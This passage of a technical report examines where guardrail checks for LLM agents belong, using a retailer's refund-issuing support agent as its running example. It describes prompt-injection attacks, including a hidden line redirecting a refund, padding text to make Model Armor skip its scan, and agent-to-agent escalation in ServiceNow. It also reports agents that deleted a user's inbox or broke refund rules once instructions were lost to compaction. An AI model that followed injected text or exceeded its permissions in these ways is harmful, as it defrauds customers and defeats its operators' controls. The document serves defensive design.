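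A project administrator can also choose "Disable", which drops every inherited floor setting, so no floor rules apply to that project's templates (saved sets of filters) or its Gemini traffic. The project's page shows the disabled status, but a security officer who checks only the organisation's settings will still see a strict floor. The retailer should therefore give very few people permission to edit floor settings, and probably nobody on a feature team.

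Someone may disable the floor for a good reason. Kong sells a gateway with a plugin that calls Model Armor. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends turning off Google's floor because the floor conflicts with the plugin and fails in some modes, such as streaming. If the retailer follows this advice, any feature in the project that calls Gemini without going through Kong may lose its screening.

When someone creates or changes a template, organisation and folder floors check whether it is strict enough, but they don't inspect live traffic. Model Armor does that only under a project-level floor or a template that an application uses. A security officer could write a strict floor for the whole organisation and assume that it screens every customer's message, without realising that it screens none and that each project still needs inspection switched on.

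A template named in a request overrides the project's floor. Google refuses to save a new template that is weaker than the floor, but a weaker one created before the floor was set may still exist. According to an earlier version of Google Cloud's floor settings guide, the paid tiers of Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring product, report such templates.

### Text that the filter skips

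Model Armor's injection and jailbreak filter screens up to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, according to Google Cloud's current limits. An earlier Google Cloud page gave the limit as 10,000 tokens, so instructions written for that limit are out of date.

If the text is longer than the limit and the filter finds nothing, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. A harness that blocks only on `MATCH_FOUND` will treat both results as safe. An attacker could exploit this by putting about 130 pages of invisible filler before the line that redirects the refund. The harness should treat a skipped check as a failed one. It could also reject any e-mail that long, since a customer complaint doesn't need 130 pages.

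Other content goes unscreened too. Model Armor skips files larger than 4 MB, scans only the first 256 links in a prompt or response, and doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64. The integration with Google's agent platform doesn't screen documents attached to prompts, so a customer's PDF receipt would reach the model unscreened unless the harness sent it to Model Armor separately.

### Failing open and failing closed

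A check can time out or return an error instead of a verdict. A system that then lets the traffic through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

Google's agent platform mostly fails open, which means it skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. But a request fails if the platform sends it to a region where the named template doesn't exist. In blocking mode, the integration also reports permission and quota problems as errors.

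Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that the customer receives a normal answer whether Model Armor approved it or never ran. It recommends tracking skipped or failed checks separately from clean results. A dashboard that counts only blocked requests would show fewer attacks during an outage.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that can send attachments to the same detector, Model Armor, makes the opposite choice by default. According to LiteLLM, it blocks a document that it can't submit for scanning, for instance because the file is too large. If the operator sets `fail_on_error` to `false`, the document goes through unscanned. A developer might change this setting to stop complaints about rejected receipts without realising that it also changes what happens in an outage.

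Suppose the retailer's features grow to one million checks a day and the checking service works 99.9% of the time. About 1,000 checks a day will fail. If the system fails open, those requests go through unchecked, and if it fails closed, it refuses them all. If 1 text in 1,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example, failing closed refuses 999 harmless requests to stop one attack, which the detector might have missed anyway.

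This calculation assumes that failures are unrelated to attacks. But an attacker who finds that very long e-mails make the check time out can send one whenever they like, and then far more than 1 in 1,000 of the unchecked texts will be hostile.

Failures also tend to cluster. An availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and all of it could fall in one afternoon. A system that fails closed would then stop every feature that depends on the service, while one that fails open would run them all without the check.

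The harness's time limit may matter more than outages do. If 2% of one million daily checks exceed that limit, 20,000 checks a day will fail even though the service never goes down. Quotas can have a similar effect. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 queries a minute for each project, while one million checks a day average 694 a minute. If they all came from one project, traffic at twice the average rate would exceed the quota.

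### Reads and refunds

An order lookup can usually continue when an injection detector is down. The lookup changes no data, and blocking it would keep the customer from finding out where her parcel is. But the check that the order belongs to her should fail closed, because skipping it could show her someone else's address. That check is a database query, so it doesn't need to depend on the remote detector.

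The choice is harder for the mailbox search. Failing open lets the model read an unscreened e-mail, and if the e-mail contains an injection, everything the agent does afterwards is suspect. The harness could let the search go ahead, record that the check was skipped and require a staff member to approve any refund in the same run. The agent would then still answer simple questions during an outage.

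The refund itself should fail closed. The harness can hold the request rather than reject it, retry the check a minute later, and pass the request to staff if the service is still down. Delaying a $38 refund by an hour does little harm, but the retailer may never recover money sent to an attacker's card.

A shared component with a single setting for everything can't treat order lookups differently from refunds. If the retailer sets its gateway to fail closed, an outage blocks both, and someone under pressure will probably switch the whole gateway to fail open. Separate settings for each tool would make that less tempting.

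### One mistake in twelve features

Suppose a team that configures its own guardrail has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in any year. With twelve independent teams, each responsible for one feature, the chance that at least one feature is affected is 46%, and an average of 0.6 features are affected each year. If one central team with the same error rate configures a guardrail for all twelve, the average is still 0.6, but it comes from a 5% chance that a mistake affects all twelve at once.

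A central team should make fewer mistakes, since it configures guardrails more often and can afford a specialist. If it halved the error rate, the average would fall to 0.3 features. But the worst case would still be losing all twelve features for a day, which a retailer may find much worse than losing one feature at a time on twelve separate days.

Monitoring can fail in the same centralised way. Turbot sells software that tracks customers' cloud settings. In June 2026 it fixed a bug that kept Model Armor floor settings in the software's records after a customer had removed them (Turbot, *gcp-modelarmor v5.0.1*, 2026). A removed filter could therefore appear to be enforced, and someone at the retailer who relied on that record would have found nothing wrong.

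A compromised gateway would be worse than a misconfigured one. A gateway that checks all twelve features can read all their traffic, and it often holds the keys to their models and tools. If an attacker slipped malicious code into a new release of the gateway's software, the code could copy those keys and customers' e-mails. It could also approve refunds that the rules forbid and write normal-looking entries in the log. Anderson's tamper-proof requirement is meant to rule out this kind of failure.

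Separate checks don't remove this danger, because twelve features written in the same language probably import many of the same packages. But those packages may not have access to every feature's keys. The retailer can limit what the gateway can access by giving it a separate, restricted key for each feature. It can install only versions that staff have reviewed, and wait a few days before adopting a new release unless the release fixes an urgent flaw. It can also ask its payment company to cap daily refunds, which limits the loss even if the gateway approves everything.

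### Versions, staged rollout and approval

Bedrock's numbered versions make a mistake easier to reverse. If version 4 of a guardrail blocks honest customers, the administrator can put version 3 back in the policy without remembering what it contained. The retailer should keep the policy file under version control too, since the region, tag and exclusion settings are in that file, not in the guardrail.

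A guardrail's behaviour can change even when its settings don't, because the vendor may update the detector behind it. Google's floor settings use the filter version marked "Stable" unless a request names a template that overrides it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* dates version 4 to 12 November 2026 and describes it as better at detecting indirect injections. That should help the support agent, but it could also change which harmless e-mails the filter flags. Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026) describes how customers can instead choose a specific version and keep it until they are ready to move, although a customer who never moves will be left with an ageing detector.

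Staged rollout limits how many features a bad change reaches. AWS recommends attaching a policy to a few accounts first, then examining the resulting combined policy in representative accounts. The retailer could start with a test account, move on to the feature that writes product descriptions, and finish with the support agent. A malformed identifier would then break one test account instead of twelve features. A change to the filters can start in inspect-only mode, provided someone sets a date for ending that mode.

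A second approver is useful mainly for changes that weaken a guardrail. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident or deception can defeat them. But changing `comprehensive` to `selective` is a one-word edit, and a busy colleague may approve it without knowing what it does. The approver should therefore see a test result with the edit, such as whether the guardrail still catches an injection planted in an e-mail. In an emergency, one person could restore the previous version alone, but disabling the guardrail would still need two people.

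### Alerts on invalid policy

AWS reports an invalid policy with a banner in the administrator's console and an entry in CloudTrail, its activity log. The command *list-accounts-with-invalid-effective-policy* lists the affected accounts. The retailer should send these alerts to whoever is on call, since people see the banner only when they open the console.

The alerts cover policies that break AWS's rules. A policy that leaves out Frankfurt, respects an application's tags or excludes the support agent's model can be valid, so it would trigger no alert. The same goes for a Model Armor project left in inspect-only mode, which is a supported setting.

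The retailer can catch these mistakes by running guardscope's readiness test on a schedule, in every region and with every model in use. For the item that must be refused, it can use an e-mail with an injection planted in it. Bedrock's responses also include information about the enforced guardrail, so a monitoring script can raise an alarm when that information is missing from ordinary traffic.

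## How do checks written into each application fail?

A check written into one feature can fail only in that feature, so the retailer no longer risks losing all twelve at once. But each team has to write its own check, keep it up to date and connect it to everything the feature can do.

### Features that ship without the check

Suppose the support agent's harness compares the card in each refund request with the card on the order. Another developer later writes a nightly job that compensates customers whose parcels arrived late. The job uses a model to read complaints, then calls the payment company directly, so its payments bypass the harness's check even though that check is still in place.

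The retailer can make this mistake harder to make by moving the check into the refund function and giving only that function the payment company's key. A job then can't pay anyone without calling the function, which runs the check even if the job's author doesn't know the check exists.

Large vendors also extend protection one application at a time. An organisation can label a document to stop Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from using its content. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, certain Office apps excluded such content, but Copilot could still use it elsewhere, such as in Teams. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that a label setting of this kind would cover all connected features that analyse Word, Excel and PowerPoint content, instead of only some, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends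 Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026). Microsoft had documented the gap, but an administrator who applied the label without reading the documentation could easily have missed it.

### The confused deputy

A missing check is dangerous because the agent usually has more authority than the people whose text it reads. Those people could turn it into a confused deputy, which is a program that someone else induces to misuse its legitimate access. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using a set *R* of permitted pairs, each made up of a user or agent and a resource they may access. An agent acting for a user is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which (user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*. For example, a customer may not read a stranger's order, but a support agent that can read every order could fetch it for the customer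 if the check is missing.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) also applies the term to attacks by someone who has no account and only controls some text that the agent reads. The courier's hidden line in Monday's e-mail is one such attack. The customer is honest and the agent is allowed to issue refunds, but the courier chooses which card receives the refund.

The June 2026 paper distinguishes capability gating from per-call authorisation. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has. Per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its specific argument values, is allowed in the current session. A check on the format of the arguments can reject a card number with a missing digit, but it can't detect that a valid card number belongs to a thief.

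Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public source code of three products to find out whether they authorise each call by default. All three limit the available tools, but none has a fixed rule that checks the argument values and refuses the call if the check fails:

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check the format of the arguments, and run it. A developer can add human approval, but the hooks that report on a call can't veto it by default.
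- LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. It asks a person only if the tool's author has programmed it to.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, restricts the permitted actions and the scope of the access key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not audit Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks.

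These products therefore leave authorisation to the developer who builds an application with them. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe this as a security bug, and a general-purpose library could hardly include a retailer's refund policy. But a developer may wrongly assume that the list of tools is the only control the application needs.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence with a LangChain program and a simulated merchant account. Instead of calling a live model, the program used a fixed output that asked to replace the account receiving the merchant's payouts with an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and so did LlamaIndex in a similar test. The tests don't measure how often a model would make such a request.

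Mellafe Zuvic cites a separate test of 27 models, using injections that presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. The gap matters to a retailer that might choose a cheap model for its support chat. However, the attacks came from one researcher's collection, and individual models varied widely.

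Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of products. They ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation specification for MCP. By default, the three libraries did nothing to confine a hijacked agent, while MCP had partial protections, such as access tokens that work on only one server. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but anyone can check their claims about the public code.

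### A check on argument values

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that uses no language model and checks each tool call before it runs. It refuses the call if:

- the tool isn't in the policy
- a restricted argument, such as an account number, isn't on the approved list
- the amount isn't a finite number between zero and the limit
- the policy requires an idempotency key, an identifier for preventing repeats, and the harness hasn't supplied one

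Any error also leads to a refusal. The policy must come from a source that the model can't influence, because an injection that changes the requested account could otherwise add that account to the approved list.

ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also refused all 48 bad test calls, which used disguises such as altered tool names, invisible characters and odd amounts. In another test, a language model tried 40 times to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the attempts that were valid but unauthorised calls. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

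Mellafe Zuvic wrote both ScopeGate and the 48 vectors, and fixed one failure that the vectors exposed, so the perfect score is for the corrected version. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

A fixed list of accounts works well for payouts because a merchant has only a few accounts. Refunds are harder because the right card depends on the order, so the retailer would have to supply that card from its order system or write the comparison itself. ScopeGate would also allow a refund to the right card for an acceptable amount even if the kettle had never been broken.

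### Copies that drift apart

The failure in ScopeGate's early version shows how easy it is to get a limit wrong. A developer might write "refuse if the amount is greater than $100". But in many programming languages a numeric field can contain NaN, short for "not a number", and testing whether NaN is greater than $100 returns false, so the refund passes. The corrected version checks that the amount is a finite number within the permitted range.

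A payment company would probably reject a refund of NaN dollars, so this bug might do no harm. But if the support agent, the returns page and the late-parcel job each have their own copy of the limit, someone has to find and fix every such mistake three times.

Routine changes cause drift too. Suppose that after a wave of fraud, the retailer lowers the largest refund it allows without staff approval from $50 to $25. The support agent's team updates its copy of the limit that afternoon, but the returns page keeps the old limit for four months because its team is busy with a redesign. A fraudster who tries both will soon learn that the returns page still gives refunds of up to $50 without approval.

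Detector thresholds can also differ between features. If one feature flags text that scores above 0.5 and another flags only text that scores above 0.9, an e-mail scoring 0.7 gets past only the second. The difference may be deliberate, since a feature that writes product descriptions can tolerate more risk than one that issues refunds. But if nobody has recorded the reason, a new developer can't tell whether the team chose 0.9 or copied it from an old example.

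The retailer can prevent some drift without moving its checks into a gateway. The three features could read the refund limit from one stored value while each still applies it in its own code.

### Checks that cover only part of the interaction

Even a well-written check may apply only to the first request. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes such a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Copilot had a safeguard that could remove private data from a web request before sending it, but according to Varonis, the safeguard didn't apply to later requests. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited it for speed.

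Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026 (Windows Central, 2026). Varonis says Microsoft has confirmed the fix, but doesn't describe what changed. It advises vendors to keep safeguards active across repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated answers. The flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

The support agent could have the same problem with retries. Suppose its harness checks and approves a refund request, but the payment company times out. The model then makes a second request, which the harness treats as a retry and sends without a check. If the second request names a different card, the harness issues a refund it never checked.

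A check can also miss some places where data is stored. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential e-mails despite a policy that should have excluded them. The policy worked for other folders, but a code error let Copilot use messages in Sent Items and Drafts. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The article points out that Sent Items was an obvious folder to test.

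Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, so the incident was less serious than a leak to outsiders. An administrator had set the policy centrally, but applying it to every folder still depended on the feature's own code.

The same policy also didn't cover files saved on a user's own computer, because Office looked up a file's label using the file's address in Microsoft's cloud storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes the fix, which began to roll out in April 2026. The Office app now supplies the label itself, wherever the file is stored.

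Delegation to another agent can leave a gap as well. AppOmni, which sells monitoring for AI agents, tested Now Assist, a set of agents from the business software company ServiceNow. An instruction planted in a support ticket led a fairly harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one, which disclosed the contents of a ticket the attacker wasn't allowed to read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the test. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring approval for powerful tools.

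If the retailer splits its support agent in two, the reception agent might confirm that the customer owns the order before passing on the case. The refund agent should confirm this again, because an injected e-mail could change the order number during the handoff. The refund agent should also have only the access it needs. In Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, a hijacked sub-agent with a shared credential could perform all 8,100 actions in the system, but only 1.5 on average when its credential covered just the delegated task. This result follows almost directly from the simulation's design, but it illustrates how much a shared credential can expose.

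### Rules that exist only in a prompt

The quickest way to add a check is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "Refund only to the card used for the order". But then nothing outside the model enforces the rule, and a persistent customer may get the model to refund a different card.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested a nearly identical rule. In a simulated shop, a customer demanded a refund to a payment method other than the one used for the purchase. Agents running on leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule even though it was in their instructions. When the paper's system, Agent-C, enforced the same rule as a condition on the tool call, the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the condition applies even when a model ignores them.

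A rule can also disappear from the context when a conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest e-mails to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), compaction removed that instruction and the agent began deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

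*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) ran a similar task 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an e-mail without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the user's instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

*Governance Decay* (2026) tested several models and found that none broke a policy when its full text was in the context. After one compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time on average, and the two worst did so 59% of the time. In a subset of the tests, the models broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 cases where it disappeared. The paper therefore proposes protecting such rules from compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*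 (2026) adds that compaction tends to keep information that the agent can read again from disk, but drops some of the rules that the agent can't recover this way.

The kettle run is too short to need compaction, and a harness that resends the retailer's instructions in full with every model call wouldn't lose them. Compaction is more likely to drop an instruction given during a long conversation, such as a staff member's message telling the agent to hold a refund. The harness should store that hold outside the conversation and have the refund function check it.

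### Turning a check off to fix a false positive

Honest customers will complain to the feature team when the mailbox detector flags their claims, but nobody will complain about an attack that gets through until somebody examines the payments. A developer may respond to the complaints by raising the threshold until they stop, or by switching the detector off for a week and then forgetting to turn it back on.

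In some products, a single setting can remove several checks at once. Now Assist lets an administrator require approval for individual tools, but AppOmni describes a setting, off by default, that lets an agent run all its tools without approval if at least one of them is allowed to. A team that turned it on to speed up a harmless lookup could also remove the approval step from a tool that sends e-mails.

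The support agent's team can usually fix the complaint by sending flagged claims to staff instead of disabling the detector. If every release must pass the test with a planted injection, disabling the detector will make that test fail, and the team will have to justify the change before releasing it.

### How often checks are missing

There is very little evidence on how often application teams omit or disable their checks. The two audits of agent libraries show what developers get by default, but not how many add their own checks. The product incidents show that gaps occur even at large vendors, but we can't estimate a rate from them because researchers examine popular products much more closely than a retailer's internal code.

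The closest counts are of tool servers on the public internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233 (41%) required no authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers in July 2026 and found authentication deficiencies in 380 (92%). The second figure also includes servers whose authentication is flawed, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

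Neither figure is a good estimate for the retailer's features. Some public servers may offer harmless tools meant for anyone. Authentication also only identifies the caller, and an authenticated support agent can still send a refund to the wrong card. The retailer would learn more by listing every program that holds a key to its payment system and testing whether each one blocks a forbidden refund.

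### The case for local checks

A failure in one application's check at least stays within that application. If the team behind product descriptions breaks its filter, the support agent's refund rule still works. The team can also undo its mistake without asking eleven other teams to accept a new release.

A team can test a local check together with the feature it protects. A developer can call the refund function with the wrong card, an excessive amount or another customer's order, and confirm that it refuses each one. These tests take milliseconds and can run every time the code changes. They would also catch a change to the order system that broke the check, such as renaming the card field. But the team still has to think of the right cases, and a large company can miss even an obvious one, as happened with the Sent Items folder.

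The strongest argument for per-application checks is that the support agent's code already looks up the facts about the customer, the order and earlier refunds, while a gateway has them only if someone supplies them.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) shows how a check can use such facts. Its harness stores lookup results as structured records outside the conversation, and a gate checks these records before any action that changes data. In one example, a customer had paid with a gift card, but the model requested a refund to his Mastercard. The gate blocked the call and returned the reason to the model. The customer then agreed to a gift card refund, and the gate allowed the corrected request.

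If a gateway made this comparison instead, the platform team would also have to maintain the retailer's refund rules and update them whenever the support agent's team changed the policy.

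## Which checks belong in the shared runtime and which in the application?

A feature's own code has the facts needed to check a refund, but a shared runtime can stop developers from leaving that check out. Two older principles of system design lead to opposite conclusions about where such a check belongs.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation favours checking all traffic at one point, because the retailer then has only that point to inspect and test. The monitor in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* is a simple case because it runs on every tool call and needs only a single string, so no feature has to supply anything else. But a single string can't show whether an order belongs to the customer in the chat, so the other principle, the end-to-end argument, favours putting that check in the application.

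### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, discuss which functions a communication network should provide and which it should leave to the applications that use it. They argue that the network can't fully provide some functions without the knowledge and help of the applications at the ends of the connection, although an incomplete version in the network may still improve performance.

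"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. A program on A reads the file from disk, the network carries it in packets, and a program on B writes it to another disk. A disk fault, a software bug, a memory error, a lost packet or a crash can damage the file. A network that guarantees every packet arrives intact removes only one of these five threats.

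The file transfer program therefore needs its own check. After B has written the file, the program reads it back from B's disk and calculates a checksum, a short value that depends on the whole contents. It compares this with the original's checksum and restarts the transfer if they differ. This check catches damage from any of the five threats, including lost packets, so the network's guarantee only reduces the number of retries.

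Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at MIT. A network there checked each packet as it passed from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the data was unprotected inside each gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts. The retailer's developers could make the same mistake if they left out an order check because they assumed the gateway handled security.

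Duplicate messages are an even closer parallel to refunds. A network can discard a duplicate that it created itself, but if an application resends a request after a timeout, the network treats it as a new message. Similarly, if the model requests the kettle refund twice, the gateway receives two well-formed requests for $38. Only code that reads the order's refund history can detect that the second is a mistake.

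Putting a function in the shared layer also imposes it on applications that don't need it. If the gateway scans every input for injections, it delays the feature that writes product descriptions from the retailer's own catalogue, even though the scan rarely protects that feature.

### How far each principle applies to agents

The part of the argument about knowledge applies to agents with little change, but the part about trust is harder to apply. A file transfer program is designed to deliver the file intact, so its own check serves the same goal. An agent that has read the courier's hidden line may be following the attacker's instructions, and a check that the model performs on itself could fail just when it is needed. The "end" for a refund should therefore be the refund function, which is ordinary code that reads the order and pays the customer.

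Moors, in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, treats trust as an important criterion for where to implement a function. Saltzer and colleagues also say a network may need to encrypt all traffic automatically so that an untrustworthy application can't expose information. They distinguish this from checking whether a user may access particular data, and say neither mechanism can fully replace the other. The retailer likewise needs to stop any feature from leaking a password and to stop one customer from reading another's order.

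A file transfer program can check the finished copy and try again, but the retailer may not be able to recover a refund sent to the wrong card, so its check has to run before the payment. Comparing refunds with the payment company's statement later can still help find mistakes, much as the audits that Saltzer and colleagues mention can find a withdrawal from the wrong bank account.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, but one component doesn't have to perform all the checks. A gateway covers only some of an agent's routes, as Toyoda and colleagues' counts showed. If the refund function holds the retailer's only key to the payment system, every refund goes through that function. It also has the order record, so under both principles the refund check belongs there.

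They conflict when several features have separate code and data for the same kind of action, or when a team has a reason to skip a check that protects someone else.

### Two questions about each check

The retailer can decide where a check belongs by asking what information the verdict needs and who must be unable to skip the check. The possible answers lead to four arrangements:

| | Skipping it harms only the feature itself | The feature's team or a hijacked agent must be unable to skip it |
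|---|---|---|
| **The request contains enough information** | A shared library that teams may use | The shared runtime |
| **The verdict needs the application's data** | The application's own code | A mandatory decision point that uses the application's policy, or a service that owns the data and that every caller must use |

Some rules shouldn't become runtime checks at all. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a rubric for choosing those that should. A rule is a good candidate if it is precise, software can observe the relevant facts before the action, and reviewing the action afterwards would be too late. For an agent that buys supplies for a company, a rule requiring approval for purchases above €5,000 scores high, while a requirement to rank suppliers fairly scores low and is left to design, audits and human review. This is a position paper by an independent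 researcher who hasn't tested the method on a real deployment, but the distinction seems sound. "Be fair to customers in disputes" would be just as hard for the retailer to enforce before a tool call.

**Injection screening of tool results** belongs in the shared runtime. A detector needs the text and the name of the tool that returned it, and the runtime has both. Many of the twelve features read outside text, and a team shouldn't be able to drop the screening to meet a deadline. Each feature's team should still decide what happens after a flag, because it can judge whether the agent can finish the task without the flagged text.

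**Jailbreak screening** also mostly belongs in the shared runtime. Abusive text under the retailer's name harms the whole company, whichever feature produced it, and a detector can usually recognise a jailbreak attempt from the conversation. Each team can write its own rules about staying on topic, because a request for a poem about kettles may be fine in a marketing feature but a waste of money in the support chat.

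**Secret detection** needs only the text and a list of patterns, such as the format of an access key. A leaked key can harm features that had nothing to do with the leak, so this check should be mandatory and shared. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that replaces secrets with placeholders in the arguments and results of tool calls. But a customer's address isn't secret from that customer, so deciding whether the agent may reveal it requires the application's data on who is in the chat and who owns the order.

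**Tool allow-list** checks require the feature's identity and the tool's name. The support agent's team is best placed to propose the list, but an injected instruction must not be able to extend it. The shared runtime should therefore enforce the list, and someone outside the team should approve additions. Koch points out that such rules are much easier to enforce when the agent has only the tools and credentials for its job. A support agent without a payroll credential can't make a payroll change even if the allow-list mistakenly permits it.

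**Refund limits** need checks in both the shared runtime and the application. The amount is in the tool call's arguments, so the runtime can send any refund above $50 to staff. But an agent could evade that limit by issuing two $45 refunds for a $90 mixer. Catching this requires the order's refund history, so the application's refund function should add up all refunds on the order, including the new one, and send the request to staff if the total exceeds $50. Both checks can read the limit from the same stored value.

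Checking **ownership of an order** requires the customer's login and the order record. The check should sit in the order service and the refund function, so that the support agent, the returns page and any future feature have to pass it.

**Answer format** checks belong in the application because the format affects only the feature that uses it. The returns page might need a structured record, while the support chat needs a few sentences of plain text. If a team gets the format wrong, its own page breaks and customers complain to that team, so the retailer gains nothing from a central check.

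### Mandatory decisions with the application's policy

A shared runtime can require a decision on every tool call, while each application supplies the rules for that decision. The platform team then maintains the enforcement mechanism, and the feature team maintains its application's rules, such as a refund policy.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is the transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the action is to ask the user first. The framework can interrupt the transfer, but someone who has the list of family members must write the code that tests the condition. Wang and colleagues leave the rules to users and organisations because they differ in how much risk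 they tolerate. A hospital may forbid an agent to change a medication dose where a research lab would allow it.

An AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and condition match. If nobody writes a rule for a new tool, the agent can apparently use it freely. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, make the opposite choice and block any tool call that no rule allows. A policy for the support agent might look like this in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

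```
forbid issue_refund  when { 50 < amount }, fallback: request user inspection
allow  issue_refund  when { 0 < amount and card == ORDER_CARD }
allow  look_up_order when { order_id in CUSTOMER_ORDERS }
allow  search_mailbox when { sender == CUSTOMER_EMAIL }
```

The harness fills in the values in capitals from the retailer's systems. Progent checks each call against the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules. A $38 refund to the card on file matches the second line and goes ahead. A $38 refund to the courier's card matches no line, so Progent blocks it and returns a message to the model. A $90 refund matches the first line and goes to a person.

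If a developer adds a fourth tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the tool doesn't work. The developer will probably discover this on the first test, whereas a forgotten check in ordinary code can go unnoticed for months.

Progent can also have a language model write the policy from the user's request and update it during the run. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one also allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of the updates needed approval.

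This protects against an injection that tries to add a permission, but the starting policy still has to be strict. Suppose it allowed refunds to any card, and the courier's hidden line persuaded the model to restrict refunds to the courier's card. The solver would correctly classify that as a narrower policy, and Progent would apply it. The retailer should use ordinary code to copy a fact as important as the card number from the order system.

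On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Neither result came with a meaningful loss in completed tasks. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with automatic approval of every policy change, the least cautious setting. Human review of the policies brought the rate on AgentDojo to zero. The developers reported these results themselves, so they deserve the same caution as the other defences' self-reported results.

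*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people write by hand and often get wrong. It also notes that Progent doesn't cover harmful text in an agent's answers. The first objection applies to any design that relies on handwritten policies. A developer in a hurry could write `allow issue_refund` with no conditions, and the runtime would approve every refund. The platform team can reduce this risk by rejecting any policy that allows a refund without restricting both the card and the amount.

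A central mechanism can also fix problems that feature teams are unlikely to notice. In *Metis* (Yu, 2026), built-in tools, plug-ins and tool servers all go through one permission gate. When a model requests several calls at once, the runtime resolves every pending approval before any call takes effect. This should prevent the sibling leak that Khan found in five frameworks. A child agent receives a copy of the gate and a restricted list of tools, so delegation doesn't remove the checks. But Yu assumes that the rules and tool descriptions are correct, so the gate doesn't protect against a tool whose description misstates its effects.

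Progent's coverage also depends on whether it runs as a library inside the agent or as a proxy. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code but doesn't cover built-in tools that don't use MCP. The library covers those tools, but each team has to install it.

### Giving the shared runtime the facts

The retailer could instead give the shared runtime direct access to the facts. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a control layer that treats each model output as a proposal and checks it against the true state of the system before acting. In a prototype for cloud infrastructure, policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and a consistency check rejected the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 ms.

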